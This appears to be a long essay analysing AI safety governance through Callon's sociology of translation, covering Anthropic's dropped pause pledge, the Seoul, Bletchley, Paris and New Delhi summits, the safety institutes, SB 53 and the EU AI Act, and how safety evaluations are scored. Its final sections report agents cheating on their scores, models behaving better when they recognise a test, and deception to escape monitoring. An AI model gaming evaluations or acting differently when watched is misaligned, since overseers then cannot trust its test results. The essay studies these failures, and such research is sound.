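The policy blames a collective action problem, but Karnofsky writes that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He focuses on the old rules' effects inside the company. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required security by then without stopping, perhaps for years. Staff could try long shots, or improve security gradually and hope the deadline did not come soon. This pressure could also distort judgement about the risks, since a company that must stop when it declares that it has reached a threshold has a reason not to declare it. He doubts that stopping alone would have alarmed the world into action, and thinks that while the evidence stayed ambiguous, people would mostly have seen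 it as crying wolf.

Williams and Freund were dismayed at first. They point out that the pledge made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger. A report in which the company admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now weaken them without offering anything in return. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, then by its own reasoning Anthropic should be campaigning for it harder than it is. They also report that some people lost trust in the company because it had let them believe the pledge was binding. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

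On reflection, they mostly accepted Anthropic's decision not to keep the pledge. Had it kept the pledge, Anthropic could have fallen behind or used the exit clause, which would have tempted it to understate its own contribution to the danger. They prefer a company that admits what it will not do. They also like the new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic must explain why it considers the risks of its models justified. But the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. Outside review is required only when the report on a highly capable model has significant omissions.

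I think the argument about incentives is the best of those in favour, but it applies to any promise whose maker decides when it falls due, including those in version 3.0. Anthropic still decides whether it has a lead, whether its competitors are careful and whether a model is highly capable. Having somebody else decide would fix this, and Anthropic states in the policy that third parties should eventually govern all the leading developers. The argument about rivals is harder to reconcile with the 2023 footnote. Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by comparing its models' risks with those others already pose, if both the board and the trust approve.

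It is debatable whether this was a trial of strength, because Anthropic says the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the pledge before the pledge required anything. Anthropic was more honest than the fishermen who emptied the reserve without notice, since it published its reasons and drew attention to the change. The practical result is similar for anyone who had counted on a pause, because the promise lasted only while the sacrifice it called for was hypothetical. Anthropic kept the safeguards of 2025, which it had found manageable.

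Later revisions tightened the policy in some places and loosened it in others. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances too, and it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, the company said it "would strongly consider" such a pause. But that version guarantees full, unredacted Risk Reports only to a group of at least 200 employees, whereas version 3.0 had promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

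### Who considered themselves bound

Williams and Freund count twelve companies, including Anthropic, with frameworks like Anthropic's. Even if all twelve were among the sixteen companies that originally signed at Seoul, at least four of the sixteen still had no such framework almost two years later, though all had promised to publish one by February 2025. Without a framework, those companies have no thresholds to be judged against.

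Publishing a framework is a low bar. Williams and Freund examined only Anthropic closely, and they say they had already thought it unlikely that the company would pause. If sympathetic specialists did not expect the most forthcoming signatory to keep its central promise, it would be rash to assume that the others felt more bound by theirs. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework is also hard to reconcile with its commitment at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. The two may be consistent because Anthropic was free to set those thresholds itself, but if so, signing committed the companies to little.

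Anthropic's own conduct was better, in that it treated the ASL-3 safeguards as a requirement and paid for them. This part of its commitment came from a detailed bargain, was specified in advance and was due soon. The parts that failed or lapsed were mostly distant or undefined when the companies agreed to them. Superalignment is the exception, because it was also a bargain and specified an exact percentage. But it had no schedule, no published accounts and nobody outside the company the team could complain to.

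### Recruits or good businessmen

The companies might have done much the same if no advocate had ever spoken to them. Customers dislike faulty products, and a terrorist attack planned with a chatbot would ruin the company that made it. Talented researchers may prefer an employer that seems to take the danger seriously, and a voluntary policy may persuade legislators to delay regulation. More recently, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, so a new framework may show only that a company is complying with the law.

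The first frameworks came before these rules, but the prospect of law may have encouraged them, since leading companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023 and could see that regulation was becoming more likely. The advocates had hoped that voluntary practices would lead to law. Karnofsky wanted companies' practices to become a floor for regulation, and Anthropic counts the new laws among its policy's successes. A company that obeys a rule the advocates inspired has also been enrolled in their programme, through legal obligation.

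Karnofsky's first aim makes the distinction even harder to draw, because embarrassment can also move a company that isn't convinced. Callon sets motives aside, but they affect what a company is likely to do next. A company that keeps its commitments only because of publicity or law will probably drop them when the publicity fades or the law changes, while a convinced one might not.

Safety work is better evidence of recruitment, rather than outside pressure, when it conflicts with revenue and no regulator or scandal is involved. Anthropic has made part of the comparison possible by putting its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Whatever it does at a loss under its voluntary policy, beyond what that document requires, is evidence of recruitment. The classifiers that annoyed its customers are a possible example, though a weak one, since they also protect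 the company from very bad publicity. Records of compute would be better evidence. If OpenAI published the share of compute it has given to alignment since July 2023, and the requests for compute it refused, outsiders could see whether alignment work shrank whenever a product needed the chips. It would be just as useful to know what a company did after a rival cut its safeguards, since a company that then cut its own was probably matching the market all along.

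Until such records appear, the answer to the third test question, whether a party gave something up to accept a role, is clearly yes only for Anthropic's 2025 safeguards, and even there the motive is uncertain. The table lists the five commitments, and its entries on what each company gained are partly inference.

| Commitment | Role accepted | What the company gained | Exit | Who could check | When keeping it became costly |
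|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter clause, 2018 | Stop competing and assist a safer rival close to AGI | Evidence of good incentives | Terms to be settled case by case | OpenAI only | Never triggered; absent from the principles of April 2026 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment pledge, 2023 | Give 20% of compute secured to date to alignment | Recruits and credibility | Recipient and timing left loose | OpenAI only; staff spoke out afterwards | Team reportedly went short; OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
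| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | Test models; pause if safeguards are not ready | A reputation for caution; influence on rivals and laws | Extreme emergency, later any careless rival; board can amend | Board, trust and designated officer | Applied ASL-3 safeguards in 2025; dropped the pause pledge in 2026 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a framework; withhold models above its risk thresholds | Governments' approval without binding rules | Each company sets its own thresholds | The public, from what companies disclose | At least four of sixteen appear to have published no framework |
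| OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Apply safeguards at High and Critical capability | Freedom to respond to rivals | May relax if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Internal advisers and a board committee | No announced use of the exit |

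## Mobilization: who spoke for experts and governments

Each company that signed at Seoul spoke for itself. The advocates also wanted to say what AI experts in general believed and what governments intended to do, but they could not ask every researcher or cabinet. Callon's biologists faced the same problem and relied on a few hundred larvae and a handful of delegates to represent the rest. In AI safety, the equivalents were a list of signatures, a summit declaration and two government institutes, which all appeared within about six months in 2023.

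### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories hold that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The preface to the *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice such concerns, and that the organizers wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. For a concern to be common knowledge, each person who has it must also know that the others do. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organizers said they hoped to move the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme.

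The sentence names nobody who should act and sets no date. Signing it did not require anyone to change their work, and several of the best-known signatories went back to building the systems in question. But signing it, unlike signing the 2015 letter, required thinking about extinction. The signatures are therefore better evidence of belief than those of 2015, though no better as evidence of what anyone would give up.

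The Center labels each signatory an "AI Scientist" or one of the "Other Notable Figures". A little over half of the first fifty names are labelled AI Scientists, and 12 of those scientists held posts at companies that develop AI. The labels are rough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is listed as a scientist, while Sam Altman of OpenAI is listed as a notable figure, as is Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The Center put famous people first, so these proportions describe the people a journalist would quote rather than the hundreds who signed.

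The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called the signatories a "historic coalition of AI experts" who were "establishing" the risk of extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. Its headline went further, saying that top scientists warned of a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The statement they signed made a weaker claim, that AI risk and nuclear war deserve attention together. The Center also enlisted the public by citing a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future.

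The press release mentions one absence, that of Meta's leaders. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had signed the 2015 letter but not this statement. The two researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for work on deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, headed the list. The Center checked signatures by email or personal contact, which is more checking than many petitions get. But a petition doesn't record who declined to sign, whereas the biologists of Brest reported their empty collectors along with the full ones.

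A survey from later in 2023 gives a fairer count. AI Impacts, the group that had earlier asked researchers how much priority safety deserved, received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave about a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. Still, many people would call a 5% chance of extinction a global priority, so the statement probably did not misrepresent the field by much, though the headline made researchers sound more alarmed than the survey found.

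### Bletchley Park

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration, which the UK government (2023) called a "world-first agreement" among leading AI nations. Most governments were not there. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries represented, and Brazil and Chile the only ones from Latin America. New Zealand joined the declaration a year later.

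*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns, at its strongest, of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. It does not mention extinction, but the governments did recognize that risks may come from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Eight years earlier, this was the specialist vocabulary of a few research groups. The governments also called fairness, privacy and the mitigation of bias "critically important", so readers from AI ethics could find something to approve of too.

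The text contains few commitments that a government could break. Those present "resolve" to cooperate, "encourage" companies to be open about their plans, and acknowledge that countries should consider a regulatory approach that favours innovation. The only promise with a date is to meet again in 2024.

One signatory, the United States, was already contesting the definition of "existential." Tech Policy Press recounts that Kamala Harris, then vice president, asked whether it is not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs. Her government signed anyway, which was easy because the declaration also covers present harms.

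The group was smaller for the practical subject of testing AI models, on which the chair issued a separate statement on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. China was not among them, and even this smaller group only "recognised the importance" of working together.

The institutes were a more substantial result. In a written account to the UK Parliament, a minister described Britain's as the world's first AI Safety Institute, a publicly funded body to test models and research safety. The government had already put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute. The United States announced its own institute during the summit, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both governments thereby accepted a role that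 required them to find staff, buy computing time and persuade companies to let outsiders in, though neither institute received the power to block a model's release.

### Who stayed out in Paris

Governments met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for what the hosts had renamed the AI Action Summit. The final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. China signed, but the United States and Britain, which had founded the first two safety institutes, did not.

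The text makes it harder to call a refusal to sign dissidence, like that of the fishermen who emptied the reserve. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and praised the earlier summits' work on safety. But they wrote more about access to AI, energy, jobs and concentrated markets, and did not mention catastrophic harm, frontier models or loss of control. A government that fully accepted the Bletchley definition could have refused to sign for that reason.

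According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson explained Britain's refusal to sign by saying that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following the US.

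The American refusal was a clearer break. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and that policies for growth should come before safety. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that the United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to inclusivity and diversity. An election had changed who spoke for the country, and the Bletchley Declaration did not bind the new administration.

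### From safety to security

Three days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's institute the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said its work "won't change". According to the same announcement, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would set up a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to bring AI into public services, so one of the developers whose models the institute tested was now a partner in the government's growth plans.

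Birtwistle was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. His complaint differs from the one that worried advocates of AI safety might make. By dropping bias while keeping weapons and cyberattacks, the government moved its institute from the broad definition of safety towards the catastrophic one. The announcement omits loss of control, but the institute did not abandon the issue and later backed the Alignment Project, an international research fund whose organizers think current methods are probably insufficient to control future systems.

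On 3 June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would still test models under voluntary agreements, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also evaluate foreign systems and help protect American technology from burdensome regulation abroad.

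Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. The list of tasks partly supports both views. Testing for dangerous capabilities continued, but the word "demonstrable" fits poorly with AI safety's founding argument, which concerns a danger that may not become apparent in time.

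Loss of control became an official concern again in 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order told American agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This brought Bostrom's word into official use, but as a label for all AI. On 16 October CAISSI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition excludes cases where an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving. Under a president hostile to regulation,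 the agencies advised developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls, a problem similar to the robot that cheats its own reward in *Concrete Problems* ten years earlier.

CAISSI was poorly placed to act as a spokesperson. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) added that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about their independence. A testing body that does not publish can still inform the government, but outsiders cannot check its claims about the models.

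### New Delhi

The next summit, in India in February 2026, drew more signatories than any before it. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), in the copy published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The United States, Britain and China all signed.

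The word "safety" does not appear in the New Delhi Declaration. A short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognizes the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, and policies that enable innovation. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that AI companies also endorsed two voluntary commitments of their own.

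Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", but the United States signed the declaration. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, argued in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) that the wide endorsement, especially by a country that had declined to sign in Paris, showed that the industry approved of the declaration's agenda. Stuart Russell was less critical, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential", and wanted countries to build on them with binding ones.

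Across the three summits, the number of signatories rose as the text became less specific about danger. Each host wanted a different meeting, so the trend may reflect France's and India's priorities as much as any collective change of mind. But advocates can no longer cite the summits as evidence that governments share their definition of the problem. The governments that supported the advocates most, through the institutes, kept the part of the programme that also serves national security.

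### A better count of the experts

The governments at Bletchley had also asked for a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio. It became the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second full edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries, along with the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations, nominated members of its advisory panel.

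The International AI Safety Report corrects several faults in how the 2023 statement represented experts. It is published repeatedly, so it can be revised, and it cites evidence for each claim. It also records disagreement. On loss of control, it reports that some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others think the outcome is severe enough to justify attention even if the probability is modest. The report makes no policy recommendations, and contributors do not have to endorse every statement in it. A sceptic can therefore take part without signing a conclusion, which LeCun could not have done in May 2023.

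The report gives a range of expert opinion without numbers, so a minister cannot tell whether one expert in ten holds a view or one in two. Its writers also have to choose whom to include, and a report about safety gives the most space to people who study it. Bengio signed the statements of 2015 and 2023, leads this report, and helped draft Europe's code for AI companies. In Callon's story, the chains of representation for scallops and fishermen both ended with the same three researchers. In AI safety, an unusual number of these chains pass through Bengio, who has clear views of his own. Publishing the range of opinion gives some protection against his views having too much influence.

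Governments had nominated the report's advisers, but their New Delhi declaration does not mention the report. The United Nations has appointed a 40-member scientific panel to work towards what its secretary-general calls "science-led governance", and this second body may soon compete for the role of spokesperson.

### What became law

Declarations ask little of those who sign them. A bill tests the same people harder because somebody will have to obey it.

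California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first serious test of the "historic coalition", whose members had agreed on a priority but disagreed about the bill. An affiliate of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Tech Policy Press contrasts it with the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which dealt with discrimination and bias as well as unintended harm, and notes that a model could satisfy either text and fail the other. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, while LeCun and Andrew Ng opposed it. OpenAI also opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government, although its chief executive had signed the extinction statement 15 months earlier. After amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

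Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings or for critical decisions, and that smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection is close to the *Blueprint*'s view of safety. Yet a year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which also applies to the largest models and concerns catastrophe. An expert group had advised him in the meantime, but the bills differ mainly in what they require.

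| Law | Status | What developers must do | Harm it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, undergo yearly audits, and withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes that include a model evading its developer's control |
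| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Close to California's, after the governor negotiated changes |
| European Union, AI Act (general-purpose models) | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | For the most capable models, test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure | Serious effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |

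Illinois has since passed a law as well. More states may follow, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than Congress, even though Democrats won both houses that month. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The result is hard to interpret because it combines the two issues, and a voter angry about a nearby data centre may have no opinion on losing control of AI.

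SB 53 keeps much of the safety field's definition. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as a critical incident if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 drops the duty in SB 1047 to withhold a dangerous model. A developer covered by SB 53 must say how it will handle catastrophic risks and then follow that plan, or face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The developer still largely decides what the plan contains, as it did under the voluntary frameworks.

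European law is stricter. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, restrict a model or order its withdrawal, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists four risks they must always examine: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An explanatory passage in the AI Act repeats, almost word for word, the phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" from the Bletchley declaration, which was not binding.

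Governments therefore followed their spokespersons further than the last two summits suggest, and in a different direction. In California and the European Union, at least, the largest developers must plan for and report loss of control, though none of these laws adopts extinction as a priority. Only the European Commission can take a model off the market.

### People who did not ask for a spokesperson

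Many critics of AI safety say that they never had delegates, unlike the dissidents of St Brieuc, who ignored theirs. *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation, argues that the debate did not arise organically, that wealthy donors shaped it, and that the philosophy behind it does not reflect a consensus in society. It calls SB 1047 perhaps the best example of the donors' influence.

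AlgorithmWatch, a European organization that investigates automated decisions, makes the fuller case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but object to three habits. The first is treating superintelligence as inevitable, which replaces the question of what AI systems people want with the question of how to align whatever is coming. The second is false precision, because the probabilities of catastrophe that experts give in polls are personal judgements, unlike the odds of a coin toss. The third is multiplying even a 1% chance of catastrophe by all the generations that might never live, which produces a loss so large that it outweighs any present injustice.

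Loi and colleagues' remaining objection is the most relevant to representation. Nobody favours extinction, so a group that campaigns against it appears to speak for all of humanity and to take no side. They call this an illusion of neutrality, because the choice of problem still directs money and attention away from other harms. They also describe how advocates gained access to lawmakers. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that advocates had access, but not what Katz advised or whether Heinrich took the advice.

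Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in the 2023 press release that governments and industry should address both present risks, such as misinformation, and the threat to human existence. Loi and colleagues do not think this is possible as long as advocates rank problems by expected value, because one kind of risk will always outrank the other.

The case for the 2023 statement, however, does not depend on concern for future generations. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, so a person who cares only about the rights of the living has reason enough to want it prevented. Russell and colleagues had already shown, with their comparison to home insurance, that the case does not require extinction to be inevitable either. The objection to false precision is sound, but it applies equally to nuclear war, and few people would stop treating nuclear war as a priority because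 they lacked a reliable estimate of its frequency.

Hendrycks's reply does not address who decides. The signatories of 2023 chose themselves, and other people have a claim to be heard on a third of a percent of public spending, a delayed product or a neglected lawsuit over a biased algorithm. Loi and colleagues want affected communities to take part in those decisions, and they propose assessing AI's impact on fundamental rights as one first step. Legislatures have partly met these demands. The European definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, and elected members voted on it.

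## Whether AI systems behave in use as they do in tests

The new laws, company frameworks and expert reports rely on claims about what AI systems do. At St Brieuc, the scallops had to cooperate before anybody could speak for them. Under Callon's rule of generalized symmetry, AI systems play a similar part, whether or not it makes sense to call them actors. A system cooperates, in this sense, if it learns the behaviour its developers train it for and then behaves in ordinary use as it did in the tests. The scallops met the first condition but only sometimes the second.

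### Before there was anything to count

When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, no AI system could be used to test his claims. His paperclip machine and treacherous turn were thought experiments. The office-cleaning robot in Amodei and colleagues' 2016 paper was also hypothetical, although the paper included a few real cases, such as a circuit that was meant to keep time but became a radio. Callon's biologists had better evidence, since they had seen the method work in Japan before they tried it in the bay.

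A thought experiment can show that a danger is possible given certain assumptions about goals and abilities, but not how often the danger arises. Nothing in it can behave differently from what its author supposed. This spared the advocates the kind of embarrassment the biologists suffered when the collectors came up empty, but it also left them with little to offer a sceptic like Andrew Ng. This lack of evidence lasted a long time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran tests in July 2026, and its *Incident Report* on them describes deception in pursuit of a goal as "largely theoretical" until recently.

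The thought experiments influenced which failures people later counted. Researchers now test for reward hacking and power seeking, which Bostrom and Amodei and colleagues illustrated mainly with imaginary machines.

### How behaviour becomes a number

In a safety evaluation, a tester puts an AI system in a situation, such as a user insisting on something false, to see whether the system gives in. A grader, which may be a fixed rule or another AI model, marks the reply as a pass or a failure. After hundreds of such situations, the tester calculates the percentage of replies that passed.

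Researchers often process the percentage further. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, measure how much of the possible improvement a training method achieves:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that resists false claims in 40% of conversations before training and 70% afterwards has closed half the gap to 100%, since 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. A model that goes from 97% to 98.5% also scores 0.5, although the first model still fails in 30 conversations out of 100 and the second in fewer than two.

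Chen and colleagues then combine three to five tests of the same failure with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n fractions together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0 of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 0.6, but the geometric mean is zero. They chose it so that a method could not score well by improving on some tests and ignoring the rest.

The result can then go into a chart, and the chart into a system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model and its tests), which can be used to judge the risk "low". Callon traced a similar chain from scallop larvae to numbers to curves. He says in a note that arithmetic is central to both science and politics, and leaves it to a future paper to explain how a count turns into power over others.

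At Brest, attentive colleagues watched the researchers count the larvae. By contrast, few outsiders can read the transcripts behind a system card, and the grader may be a model closely related to the one it grades. Callon also thought it especially hard to speak for things that have no articulate language. Language models can write, but testers still have to watch what they do, because training shapes a model's assurance that it would never deceive anyone as much as it shapes anything else the model writes.

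### Ten failures in small models

During the 1970s, specialists disagreed about whether scallops that lose their coral in summer would still lose it in waters where other scallops keep theirs. According to Callon, nobody ran an experiment until the early 1980s, when Scottish scallops with permanent coral kept it after a move to St Brieuc. AI developers likewise need to know whether trained behaviour persists in conditions that the training did not include.

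Chen and colleagues have some of the best evidence that it can. They used agents (AI systems that act over many steps) running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as automated researchers. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small openly available model for about half an hour on a single chip, and tried again after seeing the score. The agents targeted ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth), reward hacking, power seeking and invented facts. Teams of five agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours.

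The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures without a significant loss on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Chen and colleagues also kept one test per failure hidden from the agents, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains largely carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and to long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Training on a single test did not generalize in this way, which suggests that the variety of tests mattered.

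Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas. The agents' best methods did better than the researchers' ideas on all seven failures they had addressed. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

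A further experiment used a model closer to those people use. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data that raised the score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, to 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on the same kind of audit that Chen and colleagues used to judge the result, so the 65% is weaker evidence of generalization than the small models' results on unseen tests.

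Some of the automated researchers cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise its score. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating. The 2.4% is a minimum because Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the flagged cases, and it may miss what another copy of itself gets wrong.

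In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that even if no AI system sabotages the research and a solution exists, automated work could look convincing and still contain systematic mistakes that neither people nor agents notice. They expect such mistakes in vague tasks with no clear test of success, which much alignment research involves. If the mistakes went unnoticed, developers would release a misaligned system believing they had aligned it.

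Chen and colleagues accept this argument and chose a subject where they could judge methods by tests fixed in advance. This makes their result more reliable but narrower. They call their tests "only proxies" for what goes wrong in real use, and they did not check whether the improvements last after extensive further training on other tasks. The study supports the claim that developers can reduce specific, well-understood failures through training, but it does not establish whether the remaining failures are the ones nobody has written a test for.

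### Who said "low"

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic rates its own model's risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it reports the best results so far on its automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents to the audit, but said that it still has limits.

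Outsiders tested the model before its release. According to the system card, their findings were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion about how far the model speeds up AI research. The alignment rating appears in the next sentence, so the external findings are easy to misread as supporting it. METR (2026), which had ten working days of access and used five tasks, studied only the effect on AI research and wrote that its summary did not attempt to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. METR took no payment for the work, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed it off. In these documents, no outside body confirms the "low" rating.

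Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the reasoning behind the rating. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour would probably have been detected. It treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts as a separate problem, and admits that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Unlike the scallops in Callon's study, Claude might find a mistake in the research about it.

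Anthropic had previously called the risk "very low", but it changed the rating in response to evidence. In an earlier system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. If Anthropic had only wanted to reassure people, it could have kept the old rating. Still, neither rating comes with a probability, so outsiders cannot tell how large the change was or what result would lead to another.

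Results for the same model also differ from test to test. When Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, but it was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. A single rating of alignment risk has to combine conflicting results, and the people who choose the rating decide how much each result counts.

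### Systems that recognize a test

Unlike the scallop larvae in Callon's study, an AI system might behave better because it is being tested. It could recognize a test because its training data include descriptions of safety tests, and because artificial scenarios often have giveaways, such as a company with no history or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that awareness of being tested had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. They also found evidence that models acted covertly less often when they recognized a test. A low failure rate might therefore mean that training had worked, or that the model had learned to recognize tests.

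Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations it takes to be real and never misbehaves when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 2% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 4.9%. If it recognizes 20.6%, the level that Apollo Research and OpenAI reported, they will measure about 4%, which is still close to the real rate. If it recognizes 90%, they will measure 0.5%, a tenth of the real rate. On these assumptions, a continued rise from the reported level would make the measured rate far too low.

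Researchers mostly detect a model's awareness of being tested by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. A model may recognize a test without writing that it has, and Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues sensibly rejected any training method that made the model more aware of being tested, because an automated researcher could otherwise have raised its score by teaching the model to recognize tests.

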